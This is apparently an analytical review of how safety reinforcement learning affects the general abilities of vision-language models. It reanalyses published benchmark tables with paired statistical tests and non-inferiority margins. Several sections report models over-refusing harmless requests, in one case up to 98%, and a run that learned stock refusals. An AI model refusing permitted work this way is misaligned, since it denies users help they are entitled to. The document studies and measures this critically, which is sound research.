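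$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(L + G) - \frac{(G - L)^2}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Items on which both models are right, or both wrong, add nothing to the uncertainty except through $n$.

McNemar's test uses the same counts to check whether the two models differ in accuracy. If they are equally accurate, each changed item is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a fair coin toss. The test computes the probability that $L + G$ tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts. In Python, scipy's `binomtest(L, L + G, 0.5)` gives the exact two-sided result. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version, which tests only for a loss in accuracy and is more sensitive to it. With 20,282 items, of which about 4% changed, it detected a fall of only 0.3 points in a compressed 70-billion-parameter model.

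*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's accuracies before and after training don't show how many correct answers it has kept, because new correct answers may offset lost ones. Losing 90 correct answers and gaining 70 changes accuracy by the same amount as losing 20 and gaining none, but the second result is far stronger evidence of a decline.

A test with too few items can miss a real difference between the models, so a non-significant result doesn't show that they are equally good. To show that the trained model has retained its visual reasoning ability, a developer needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable loss. With a margin of 2 points, the model passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for its change in score is above −2.

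The developer should set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any result passes with a wide enough margin. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) set a margin of 0.17 in advance to test whether training in one subject had left others unharmed. The margin applied to a measure of how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Safety training has no standard margin, and a sensible one depends on how much ability the developer would give up for the expected gain in safety.

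### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a VLM answers 700 of 1,000 test items correctly before safety training and 680 after. Its answers change from right to wrong on 90 items and from wrong to right on 70, so 610 are right both times and 230 are wrong both times.

The change is −2.0 points. The standard error is $\sqrt{160 - 0.4}/1000$, or about 1.26 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −4.5 to +0.5. (Treating the two scores as if they came from different items would give about 2.07.) McNemar's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.13, or 0.07 one-sided, so the fall is not significant at the usual 5% level. But the interval extends well below −2, so the developer has not shown retention within 2 points either, though the model would have passed with a margin of 5 points.

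If 16% of items change, as here, and the true change is zero, a test needs about 3,100 items to have an 80% chance of showing retention within 2 points. Few image tests are that large. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons between compressed and full-precision language models routinely use too few items to detect the differences they are supposed to detect, and many retention claims are probably based on too few items as well.

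The developer then reads the 90 lost items and finds 40 wrong answers, 25 refusals, 15 answers that the parser could not read and 10 that the length limit cut off. Using a better parser, the developer finds that 12 of the 15 unreadable answers were right. With a higher length limit, the model answers 8 of the 10 cut-off items correctly. That recovers 20 items and raises the trained model's score to 700, the same as the base model's.

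The base model needs the same treatment. Suppose it had also answered 30 of the 70 gained items correctly, but in an unreadable or cut-off form. Counting those answers raises its score to 730. For simplicity, assume that no other item changes and that the 25 refusals are the only ones from either model.

| Scoring | Both right | Lost | Gained | Both wrong | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
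| Original | 610 | 90 | 70 | 230 | −2.0 | −4.5 to +0.5 |
| Better parser and higher limit for both models | 660 | 70 | 40 | 230 | −3.0 | −5.0 to −1.0 |
| As above, without the 25 refused items | 660 | 45 | 40 | 230 | −0.5 | −2.4 to +1.3 |

After fair rescoring, the loss is larger and statistically significant (p ≈ 0.006), because the base model's format problems had made it look smaller. Most of the loss comes from over-refusal. On the items the model attempted, it lost only half a point, but the interval extends slightly below −2, so it remains unproven that the model retained its reasoning to within 2 points.

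The last row needs careful interpretation because the refused questions are not a random sample and may be unusually easy or hard. The developer can reword those 25 questions to sound more innocuous, ask both models again, and see whether the trained model solves them.

With several evaluation seeds, the model may answer an item correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. Running 1,000 items three times doesn't produce 3,000 independent results, so the developer should average each item's score over the seeds and then compare the averages item by item. Kübler and colleagues provide a permutation test for scores that are not simply right or wrong, and this test also suits MM-Vet, which gives partial credit.

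### Why an average can hide a loss

An 8-point loss on MM-Vet and a 2-point gain on each of four other tests average to zero, which hides the loss. Pooling all the questions can also hide it when the tests differ in size. The five image tests in the minimal set have 6,618 questions, 218 of them from MM-Vet, so an 8-point loss there would lower the pooled score by only about a quarter of a point.

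*CapTrack* (2026), which measures forgetting after the later stages of language-model training, found that models whose average performance barely changed often had substantial losses in particular groups of abilities. The losses were largest in robustness, behavioural preferences and consistency over several turns of conversation.

Kübler and colleagues offer a pooled test, which is best at detecting a small decline across all benchmarks, and a "max-drop" test, which checks whether the largest decline on any single benchmark is greater than chance would explain. For one 8-bit version of a Llama model, pooled accuracy fell by only 0.11 points (p = 0.21), but the max-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014. This may reflect a real loss on one benchmark, although they compared many model versions and one such result could be due to chance.

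The max-drop test corrects for the number of benchmarks. A developer who tests six benchmarks separately at the 5% level has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, if the results are independent. A claim that the model has kept every ability needs no such correction, but the model must then pass the margin on each benchmark separately. MM-Vet, which tests free-form answers, has only 218 questions. If training changes 16% of the model's answers, the interval is roughly 5 points either way, so the result will usually be inconclusive with a 2-point margin.

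## Results when the reward covers only safety and helpfulness

SaFeR-VLM lost between five and ten points on average on general benchmarks in tests by Xu and colleagues. SafeGRPO, which Rong and colleagues published a month later, seems to show the opposite. Its reward also covers only safe behaviour and willingness to answer harmless requests, yet the average over five general benchmarks rose for both model sizes. It is probably the most favourable published evidence that safety RL does not reduce general performance. CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

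### What SafeGRPO rewards

Rong and colleagues trained the 4B and 8B "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Their training set has 3,000 pairs of an image and a request. Most come from VLGuard and SPA-VL, a collection of safety preferences, and the team also rendered 300 text-only requests as images. GPT-5 scored the image, the text and their combination for safety from 0 to 10. The team labeled scores of 0 to 3 "unsafe" and scores of 7 to 10 "safe". They discarded pairs if any score fell in between or if GPT-5 had low confidence in any of the three scores.

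As described earlier, the model captions the image and labels the image, the text and their combination before it answers or declines. In full, the reward is

$$R = I_{\text{format}} \times (0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}})$$

$I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if all the labels and the final answer appear in the required order, and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{tag}}$ is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong and 0.5 if it is right, plus 0.25 each for a correct image label and a correct text label when the combination label is right. $R_{\text{behaviour}}$ is 1 if the model labels the combination correctly and then declines or responds as it should.

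One example is a request to make a poisonous gas from the cleaning products in a photograph. The image is safe, but the text and the combination of the two are unsafe. A model that gets all three labels right and declines earns a reward of 1. If it wrongly labels the image unsafe and declines, it earns 0.875. If it gets every label right but explains how to make the gas, it earns 0.5. If it labels the combination safe, it earns 0, even if it declines.

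Since the reward never checks the caption or the final answer for accuracy, any improvement in chart reading is a side effect.

### Scores before and after

| Test | 4B base | 4B SafeGRPO | 8B base | 8B SafeGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 85.92 | 87.75 | 91.92 | 93.26 |
| IconQA | 83.60 | 86.20 | 87.70 | 86.90 |
| MathVista | 60.70 | 64.80 | 60.00 | 61.10 |
| MM-Vet | 63.44 | 64.36 | 62.89 | 64.27 |
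| POPE | 87.70 | 87.40 | 87.40 | 88.20 |
| Average | 76.27 | 78.10 | 77.98 | 78.75 |

Eight of the ten scores rose. The 8B model's score fell by 0.8 points on IconQA, and the 4B model's fell by 0.3 points on POPE. MathVista accounts for almost half of the 4B model's average gain.

Safety also improved, without an increase in refusals of harmless requests. On three sets of jailbreaks, the average safety score rose from 90.60 to 99.21 out of 100 for the 4B model and from 89.28 to 99.02 for the 8B model. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that oversensitive models tend to decline, the refusal rate fell slightly, from 27.00% to 24.33% for the 4B model and from 21.00% to 20.00% for the 8B model.

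### How much of this is noise?

Rong and colleagues report a single score for each model and test, with no error bars, seeds or question counts. Every MathVista, IconQA and POPE score is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests that each test used 1,000 questions. The ScienceQA scores are consistent with using the 2,017 questions in its test set that have an image.

On MathVista, the 4B model went from 607 correct answers to 648. If 16% of the answers changed between right and wrong, as in the constructed example above, the standard error is 1.26 points and the 95% interval for the change runs from about +1.6 to +6.6 points. That looks like a real gain for this particular trained model, but a second training run might have given a different result. Three GRPO runs in *PRIOR* differed on MathVista with a standard deviation of 1.05 points, and adding that variation widens the interval to between +0.9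 and +7.3. The MathVista gain was also the largest of ten changes. If training had no effect, the largest of ten independent changes would be this extreme about 12% of the time.

The 8B model's gain of 1.1 points on MathVista is well within the noise, with an interval from about −1.4 to +3.6. On MM-Vet, the gains of 0.92 and 1.38 points amount to two and three questions out of 218, and the interval is roughly 5 points either way. The ScienceQA gains are more persuasive because they were similar for both models (37 and 27 questions).

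These results make a large loss unlikely, since a fall like SaFeR-VLM's 16 points on MM-Vet would have been clearly visible. But the results do not establish that losses were at most 2 points on every test. Even if only 10% of answers changed, the interval would extend to about −2.8 for IconQA at 8B and about −2.3 for POPE at 4B. The interval for MM-Vet extends further for both models.

### Base models that score too low

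The 8B base model scores 60.0 on MathVista, while the 4B base model scores 60.7, although a larger model from the same family should normally do better at visual mathematics. The 4B model is also slightly ahead on MM-Vet and POPE, but the 8B model leads by 6.0 points on ScienceQA and 4.1 on IconQA.

The MathVista figures look stranger when compared with scores for an older model. Xu and colleagues measured 67.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a previous-generation model that does not reason at length by default, and Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 67.8 in *Pragma-VL*. It is hard to believe that a newer, slightly larger model built for reasoning is really more than seven points worse. Even after SafeGRPO training, both Qwen3-VL models score below the older one. Rong and colleagues do not compare their base scores with those published by the Qwen team, which would have been a quick way to find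 a problem.

A length limit is one plausible cause. The model could write at most 4,096 tokens during training, and the paper gives no separate limit for evaluation. A "Thinking" model can easily exceed 4,096 tokens on a hard geometry problem, and the 8B model may do so as often as the 4B model. Another possible cause is a parser that misses answers outside the expected format. Either would lower scores more on MathVista than on ScienceQA because MathVista solutions are long.

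SafeGRPO training would help with both truncated answers and answers the parser misses. An answer cut off at the token limit fails the format check and earns no reward, so the model has a strong incentive to finish in time and mark its answer clearly. The 4B base model was marked wrong on 393 MathVista questions. If it solved 41 of those but lost credit because of the token limit or the parser, better formatting could account for the whole gain.

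This explanation is also unproven, because the paper does not report how many of the base model's answers were cut off or unreadable. Anyone with the two models could test it in an afternoon by counting those answers and rescoring the saved outputs.

### Is better reasoning the explanation?

Rong and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning, which they say the training encourages. Another explanation they give is that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does.

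The paper does not test the first explanation. Its ablation compares the 8B base model with versions trained with only the tag reward or only the behaviour reward, but it reports only safety scores, not MathVista scores. The two parts of the reward work better together for safety. A run that rewarded only the format would be more informative, because if it raised MathVista scores as much as the full method did, the safety labels would have had nothing to do with the gain.

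The captioning step might also contribute to the results, because describing an image before answering could help with visual problems. *SafeCap* helps check this by measuring the effect of captioning before any training, on four Qwen3.5 models and six vision tests.

| Model, before training | Direct answer | Caption, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48.52 | 45.59 |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base | 46.15 | 38.98 |
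| Qwen3.5-4B | 56.43 | 51.98 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 53.34 | 53.13 |

Captioning lowered every model's average score. Part of the decline may be a formatting problem, because Qwen3.5-2B-Base fell from 43.48 to 19.63 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and a drop that steep is hard to attribute to perception with much confidence. Still, the results give no reason to expect captioning alone to improve scores.

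*SafeCap* trains with GRPO on safety data only. Its reward combines caption quality with an answer score, $u\gamma^h$, where $u$ rates from 0 to 5 how well the answer meets the legitimate need, $h$ rates its harmfulness on the same scale, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. *SafeCap* claims that this training keeps vision scores comparable or improves them, based mainly on a comparison with an untrained model that also writes a caption first. For Qwen3.5-4B, that baseline scores 4.45 points below the untrained model's direct answers, so a trained model could improve on it by four points and still score lower than the original model did without captions. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is a better case for the method, because captioning barely lowers that model's scores. Training raised its safety average by 19.0 points and left its vision average essentially unchanged.

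### Why the supervised comparators collapsed

SafeGRPO looks best when compared with supervised fine-tuning. Rong and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen3-VL models on two safety datasets, VLGuard and the one introduced in *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025), with the following results.

| Test | 4B VLGuard | 4B Think in Safety | 8B VLGuard | 8B Think in Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
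| ScienceQA | 7.19 | 76.05 | 5.60 | 39.51 |
| IconQA | 13.30 | 78.20 | 9.00 | 49.50 |
| MathVista | 18.50 | 53.00 | 20.10 | 58.90 |
| MM-Vet | 27.15 | 52.24 | 30.92 | 48.99 |
| POPE | 16.60 | 34.20 | 19.20 | 63.20 |
| Average | 16.55 | 58.74 | 16.94 | 52.02 |
| MOSSBench refusals (%) | 98.33 | 68.67 | 95.00 | 64.00 |

In the VLGuard results, most of the 4B model's replies on POPE contained no answer that the scorer could count. Guessing alone earns about 50%, but the model scored 16.6%, so a loss of visual ability cannot explain the results. Only about 19% of its replies had a countable answer if the model was as accurate as before on those replies, or about 33% if it was guessing.

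Refusals are a likely cause of the lower scores, since the same model declined 98.33% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. Rong and colleagues also blame the fine-tuned model's failure to put its answers in the required format, such as a LaTeX box. They do not say how much each problem contributed. Format alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the 4B model's score also fell from 63.44 to 27.15 on MM-Vet, where a language model grades free-form answers and no box is needed.

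The erratic results in Think in Safety also suggest that refusals and formatting lowered the scores. The 8B model lost only 1.1 points on MathVista but 38.2 on the much easier IconQA. On POPE, the 4B model scored below chance while the 8B model stayed above it. A loss of perception that left the 8B model unable to count circles should also have hurt its visual mathematics. Nor can such a loss have started in the vision encoder or the connector, since Rong and colleagues froze both during fine-tuning and the language model received the same visual tokens as before.

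The fine-tuning settings probably made the results worse. The fine-tuning updated all the language model's weights for three passes over the data, with a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the rate for SafeGRPO. Learning rates for the two kinds of training are not directly comparable, but a fair test would have tried several rates for each and compared the models at similar levels of safety. The paper reports only one rate for each. SafeGRPO also had a KL penalty, which the description of the fine-tuning does not mention.

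In their own paper, Lou and colleagues used a much gentler procedure, training small add-on matrices (LoRA, with rank 8) for 1.5 passes over the data at the same nominal learning rate. To build their dataset of 4,394 examples, 977 of them harmless, they had one model describe each image in words and a text-only reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, write the safety reasoning from the description and a set of guidelines. They then filtered the results. The success rate of FigStep attacks, which put harmful text in an image, fell from 72.20% to 15.80% for R1-Onevision, one of the two models they trained.

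Lou and colleagues report no general benchmark. They say that the trained models can still produce coherent reasoning, and they support this with examples. Their ablation helps explain VLGuard's poor results. When they removed the reasoning from their training examples and kept only the answers, the models tended to reply with brief refusals and no reasoning. VLGuard's answers are also brief, so fine-tuning on them can teach a "Thinking" model to stop producing reasoning.

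Zong and colleagues, who created VLGuard, titled their 2024 paper *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. An average of 16.55 is hard to reconcile with that title, but other experiments suggest that the collapse is not typical. The Qwen2.5-VL-3B model that Xu and colleagues tested after VLGuard training lost only 4 points on average. However, it lost 23 points on MM-Vet, so "almost no cost" still understates the loss on free-form answers.

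Other safety datasets seem to preserve general ability better. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning InternVL2.5-8B on safety questions about several images raised its average on five general benchmarks by 0.83%. *MSR-Align* (2025), which fine-tunes reasoning models on worked examples that cite safety rules, also claims to maintain or improve general reasoning. SafeGRPO's results therefore show that it beats one harsh form of supervised fine-tuning, but they don't show that supervised fine-tuning necessarily damages a model's general ability.

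### Helpfulness learned from safety prompts

A developer can use human or machine judgements of which answers are more helpful instead of SafeGRPO's fixed rules. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety for the same pairs of answers. Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, also includes harm ratings of minor, moderate or severe.

Their training maximizes helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a limit. In outline, the problem is

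$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\theta) - b\bigr)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $J_R$ is the expected helpfulness reward, $J_C$ is the expected harm and $b$ is the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ works like a price on harm. It rises while the model's answers exceed the limit and falls again once they are below it, so the developer does not have to choose a fixed balance between the two goals. Ji and colleagues found this kind of training highly unstable with images and added a bound to steady it.

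Safe RLHF-V reports that safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. Neither figure measures general ability. The images in its dataset, BeaverTails-V, came from web searches covering 20 categories of harm, and a VLM wrote eight prompts for each image. Even the helpfulness judgements therefore mostly concern sensitive requests.

Wen and colleagues provide evidence that training for this kind of helpfulness does not protect visual mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the BeaverTails-V helpfulness judgements with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely, without sampling new answers. Its MathVista score fell from 67.8 to 48.4. Training on the harmlessness judgements instead lowered the score to 51.8.

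That experiment used DPO rather than Safe RLHF-V's constrained reinforcement learning, so it shows a risk in the data but doesn't measure whether the method reduces general ability. Wen and colleagues reproduced Safe RLHF-V with their own reward models and reported its safety results, but left it out of their general benchmarks.

### Adding ordinary questions to the mix

Pragma-VL, the method that Wen and colleagues propose, scores answers for safety and helpfulness but also trains on ordinary questions. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, published it in 2026. The training has three parts:

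1. Six VLMs answer each question in a dataset called PragmaSafe. GPT-4o rates every answer from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and decides how much each should count for that question. For a completely harmless question, only helpfulness counts. For a request for something dangerous, only harmlessness does. A reward model learns to predict the ratings and the weighted total.
2. The VLM gets a "cold start". Its vision encoder learns to group images by how severe their risk is, and the model then goes through supervised fine-tuning on 9,772 examples, about a tenth of which ask it to identify the danger in an image.
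3. GRPO trains the VLM with the weighted total as the reward. The model writes 32 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and 20% of the prompts are general questions with no safety purpose.

GPT-4o's top helpfulness rating requires an accurate answer, and the reward model takes the image as input. A wrong answer to a general question should therefore score lower if the reward model detects the mistake. The reward is still a learned judgement of helpfulness rather than a check against a known answer, but it covers many more of the model's ordinary tasks than SafeGRPO's rules do.

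The general benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B include everyday photographs (GQA and VQAv2), text in images (TextVQA) and pictures taken by blind people (VizWiz).

| Training | MathVista | ScienceQA | GQA | VQAv2 | TextVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.80 | 88.48 | 60.74 | 83.60 | 83.75 | 72.53 |
| Pragma-VL | 67.20 | 89.06 | 61.42 | 84.20 | 83.75 | 78.90 |
| SFT on PragmaSafe | 66.50 | 89.01 | 59.57 | 81.29 | 81.83 | 68.64 |
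| DPO on PragmaSafe | 52.40 | 88.86 | 61.23 | 83.84 | 83.94 | 73.81 |
| DPO on BeaverTails-V, harmlessness | 51.80 | 85.93 | 56.25 | 80.31 | 78.32 | 64.26 |
| DPO on BeaverTails-V, helpfulness | 48.40 | 86.06 | 59.57 | 81.97 | 82.84 | 68.85 |

Pragma-VL's average rose from 76.15 to 77.42, but most of that gain came from VizWiz. The average gain on the other five tests was only 0.25 points. Many VizWiz questions can't be answered from the photograph, so the model may have improved partly by becoming more willing to say so. Its MathVista score fell by 0.6 points, which is well within the noise.

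DPO on PragmaSafe lowered the MathVista score by 15.4 points, while scores on the other five tests all rose a little. A developer who ran only those five tests would have concluded that nothing was lost. The paper does not break down the lost items, so some of the fall may come from refusals or unreadable answers. SFT on PragmaSafe lowered the average by only 1.7 points, far less than the collapse in the experiments by Rong and colleagues.

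Wen and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older and weaker model. Its average score rose from 61.98 to 62.34. It gained 2.8 points on ScienceQA but lost 1.5 on VQAv2 and 1.2 on VizWiz. The paper reports that Pragma-VL achieves the top VQAv2 score for both models, but the base LLaVA scored higher, with 76.46 against 75.00. LLaVA's MathVista result is weak evidence of either a gain or a loss, because the base model scored only 24.3.

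These results are weaker evidence about safety rewards in general because PragmaSafe, which was used in training, draws some of its general questions from ScienceQA and VQAv2, which are also among the tests. It also includes questions from MathV360K, a collection of visual mathematics problems. Familiarity with the type of question may have produced some of the gains, or it may have concealed losses elsewhere.

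The ablations cover only safety benchmarks. They show that the cold start and GRPO both make the model safer, but not which part of the method kept the MathVista score stable. It could be the general prompts, the accuracy requirement in the ratings, or GRPO itself. Finding out would require at least a run without the general prompts.

GRPO cannot be the whole explanation, because Wen and colleagues also used it in an experiment that went badly. They replaced their reward model with a simpler one that predicts a single overall score. The VLM learned to give stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests, and its answers won only 13.94% of helpfulness comparisons with the base model's on BeaverTails-V. SaFeR-VLM's losses also came from GRPO training.

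*Meerkat-VL*, a method presented at ICML 2026, tries to prevent such stock answers by rewarding accurate perception. Its training data has detailed labels for implicit risks, which arise when neither the image nor the request is openly dangerous. The model checks its reading of the image and its response, and these checks contribute to the reward. The reward penalizes answers that follow a safe template without correctly identifying the risk. The abstract reports gains of 16% in safety, 13% in helpfulness, and 32% in safety on implicit risks, but names no general benchmark. The method rewards the perception needed to spot a hazard in a scene, and a model could improve at that without getting better at reading values from a chart.

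## Results when capability rewards are added

SafeGRPO, which did not reward performance on general tasks, raised average scores on general benchmarks by less than two points. Ding and colleagues rewarded general tasks as well as safety, and their main model, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, gained 7.7 points on average. About three quarters of that gain came from the two tests that depend least on images, and the model lost 11.4 points on instruction following. Their results show that one course of training can make a model both safer and better at hard problems, but not that the safety part of the training helped with the problems.

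### How COSMO-RL trains a model

COSMO-RL, the method of Ding and colleagues, has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Stronger "teacher" models write long solutions to problems in mathematics, logic and image understanding. Some of the teachers read only text, so the team first turns the images into structured descriptions. The VLM learns to reproduce the solutions that pass a set of quality checks.
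2. Reinforcement learning on general tasks alone.
3. Reinforcement learning on safety, values and general tasks together. The harmful prompts include reworded and disguised versions, to prepare the model for jailbreaks.

General tasks come first because Ding and colleagues found that models tend to forget their safety training when they later train on complex tasks.

The reward is a weighted sum of four parts, with weights on comparable scales so that no part dominates:

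$$R = w_1 R_{\text{visual}} + w_2 R_{\text{helpful}} + w_3 R_{\text{format}} + w_4 R_{\text{task}}$$

- $R_{\text{visual}}$ is higher when the answer mentions the key visual elements. Qwen2.5-VL-72B does the checking.
- $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is a score from the same model for helpfulness and awareness of risk.
- $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the reasoning appears exactly once between the required markers, and 0 otherwise.
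- $R_{\text{task}}$ depends on the kind of prompt. Separate scoring models rate safety, values and knowledge. The knowledge scorer learned to treat a correct answer as a bad one if the model was unsure of it, to discourage lucky guesses. For other general prompts, Qwen2.5-VL-72B rates completeness, coherence and relevance.

The main experiment trains Qwen2.5-VL-72B and uses a copy of the base model to grade much of its work. The grader may well fail to detect misreadings that it would make itself.

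The optimizer's drift penalty also differs from the usual KL penalty in GRPO because it measures distance from the model that generated the current batch of answers, not from the base model. This keeps each update small but doesn't limit how far the model moves over the whole run.

### Scores on general benchmarks

Ding and colleagues applied the method to three VLMs.

| Test | Qwen 72B before | Qwen 72B after | Qwen 7B before | Qwen 7B after | InternVL3-78B before | InternVL3-78B after |
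|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 67.2 | 70.9 | 49.6 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| MathVista | 74.8 | 76.1 | 66.2 | 71.2 | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.4 | 59.9 | 23.2 | 27.5 | 44.6 | 52.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 59.6 | 30.3 | 30.3 | 48.5 | 57.1 |
| GAOKAO-MM | 73.1 | 78.2 | 51.2 | 76.2 | 69.7 | 71.8 |
| Average | 61.2 | 68.9 | 44.1 | 52.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 |

None of the 15 scores fell, which is good evidence against a large loss on tests of this kind. But the averages are a poor measure of visual reasoning, because GPQA Diamond and some OlympiadBench problems have no images. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the OlympiadBench score rose by 19.5 points and the GPQA Diamond score by 9.1, while the other three rose by an average of 3.4.

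Ding and colleagues give no error bars. If they used the usual question sets and 16% of the answers changed between right and wrong, the 95% intervals for the 72B model's gains are about +1 to +6 points on MMMU, +2 to +8 on GAOKAO-MM and −1 to +4 on MathVista. The gains on MMMU and GAOKAO-MM are probably real for this trained model, but the MathVista gain could be noise.

InternVL3-78B shows the same pattern more sharply. It gained more than 8 points on both OlympiadBench and GPQA Diamond but an average of only 0.9 points on the other three tests. The team converted some of this model's image-based training data into plain text, which may partly explain the uneven gains.

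The 7B model differed in that it gained nothing on GPQA Diamond and made more than 60% of its total gain on GAOKAO-MM, where it rose by 25 points and overtook the untrained 72B model. A jump that large on one test in Chinese suggests a change in answer format or language as much as a change in ability. The 5-point gain on MathVista is easier to believe because the base score of 66.2 is close to the 67.6 and 67.8 that Xu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues measured for the same model. A badly run baseline could therefore explain only about a third of the gain.

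Ding and colleagues do not compare their base scores with the scores the models' developers published. The comparison matters most for MMMU, because a base score three or four points too low would account for the 72B model's whole gain.

### The loss on instruction following

On IFEval, the 72B model's score fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so the drop is nearly five times the standard error of the difference, which is about 2.4 points even if one ignores the pairing of the answers. This contradicts Ding and colleagues' description of the result as "no significant drop" and their abstract's claim that the training maintains or improves instruction following.

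In their discussion section, Ding and colleagues more candidly name instruction following as the main area where safety and general ability still conflict. But safety training may not have caused the loss. If IFEval's program checks the reasoning along with the answer, a model that has learned to reason at length will more often break rules such as a ban on commas. A reward for completeness could also push the model past a word limit. Reading the failed answers would distinguish between these explanations. Testing the model after each training stage would show when the loss began, but Ding and colleagues report IFEval only for the 72B model, before and after all the training.

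A developer whose software depends on exact output formats would probably notice this loss sooner than the gain on MMMU.

### What happened without parts of the reward

Ding and colleagues also trained versions of the 72B model without the visual part of the reward, without the helpfulness part, and without both. MSSBench, one of their safety tests, has 1,960 image-request pairs, half safe and half unsafe. The last two columns give the percentage of each half that the model handled correctly.

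| Reward | MMMU | GAOKAO-MM | OlympiadBench | MSSBench, safe | MSSBench, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 70.89 | 79.93 | 64.25 | 86.50 | 55.33 |
| No visual part | 72.00 | 78.64 | 64.18 | 89.17 | 38.50 |
| No helpfulness part | 71.89 | 76.93 | 63.98 | 94.17 | 44.00 |
| Neither | 71.68 | 77.40 | 63.87 | 69.83 | 71.00 |

MMMU scores were slightly higher without these parts, by at most about ten questions out of 900, while GAOKAO-MM scores were 1.3 to 3.0 points lower. Together, the results give no sign that rewarding the model for mentioning key visual elements made it better at general visual tasks.

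The visual part seems to matter for safety. Without it, the model handled far fewer unsafe cases correctly. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a more cautious model, but elsewhere they treat a higher score in the same column as better, which would mean the model became more permissive. Removing both parts instead produced the most cautious model of the four, so the two parts interact in a way that is hard to interpret from one run each.

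The full model scores 64.25 on OlympiadBench in this comparison but 59.9 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why. Its scores also differ on GAOKAO-MM (79.93 here, 78.2 in the main results) and on FLAMES, a Chinese test of values (82.82 here, 65.3 in the main results). Its MMMU and MSSBench scores match, so the model is probably the same and the question sets or scoring may have changed. The OlympiadBench difference alone is larger than the 72B model's average gain on MMMU, MathVista and GAOKAO-MM.

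Every version in this comparison received both safety and capability training, so it cannot show what either contributed.

### SafeWork-R1 is largely the same experiment

*SafeWork-R1* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) came out in July 2025, three months before COSMO-RL. Its contributors include Yizhuo Ding, the first author of COSMO-RL. Training begins with the same three stages (supervised fine-tuning, then the two rounds of reinforcement learning with the four-part reward) and continues with two more.

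The first additional stage encourages shorter reasoning. It sorts the model's answers to each general question by length, then slightly raises the advantage of every answer in the shorter half and slightly lowers the advantage of correct answers in the longer half. Safety and values training continues during this stage. In the second additional stage, the model learns to search the web, read what it finds and state how confident it is.

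Despite the extra training, the 72B model's general scores match COSMO-RL's to the last decimal on all five benchmarks and on IFEval, but its safety scores differ.

| Test | Base | COSMO-RL | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 70.4 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| MSSBench | 53.8 | 70.9 | 74.8 |
| SIUO | 38.2 | 79.6 | 90.5 |
| Average of the five general benchmarks | 61.2 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| IFEval | 86.3 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

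Two more stages of reinforcement learning would be unlikely to reproduce six scores exactly, even though they might leave general ability roughly unchanged. For the 7B model, even the safety scores in the two papers match, although the SafeWork-R1 version went through all the extra stages. Both papers most likely report the same set of measurements, and it is unclear which model those measurements describe. AI45Research's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, repeats the five general scores. All three sources should count as one result, not as independent confirmations.

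The text of *SafeWork-R1* reports that the 7B model gained 15.0 points on GAOKAO-MM, but the scores in its results differ by 25.0. If 15.0 is correct, the model's average gain is 6.1 points, not 8.1.

The headline result for general ability is an average improvement of 13.45% over seven benchmarks. The reported scores support this figure only as an average of relative changes, in which OlympiadBench's rise from 40.4 to 59.9 counts as 48%. On the six benchmarks with reported before-and-after scores, including IFEval, the average gain is about 4.5 points.

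Scores after each stage would be the most useful evidence in either paper. Shanghai AI Lab plots safety against general ability for checkpoints during training and says the two improve together, but it reports general scores only for the base model and the finished one. The plot doesn't show IFEval or the image tests separately, so readers can't tell in which stage the IFEval score fell or whether the safety stage helped with images.

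### The shared-reasoning argument

Ding and colleagues believe that safety and general ability grow together because safe behaviour depends on strong reasoning. In one of their examples, a photograph shows a judge at his desk with a gavel, and the user asks for a polite way to bring up spending money on something they need from "him". Neither the image nor the text is dangerous on its own. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave tips for making the purchase politely, while the model trained with COSMO-RL identified the request as a possible attempt to bribe a judge.

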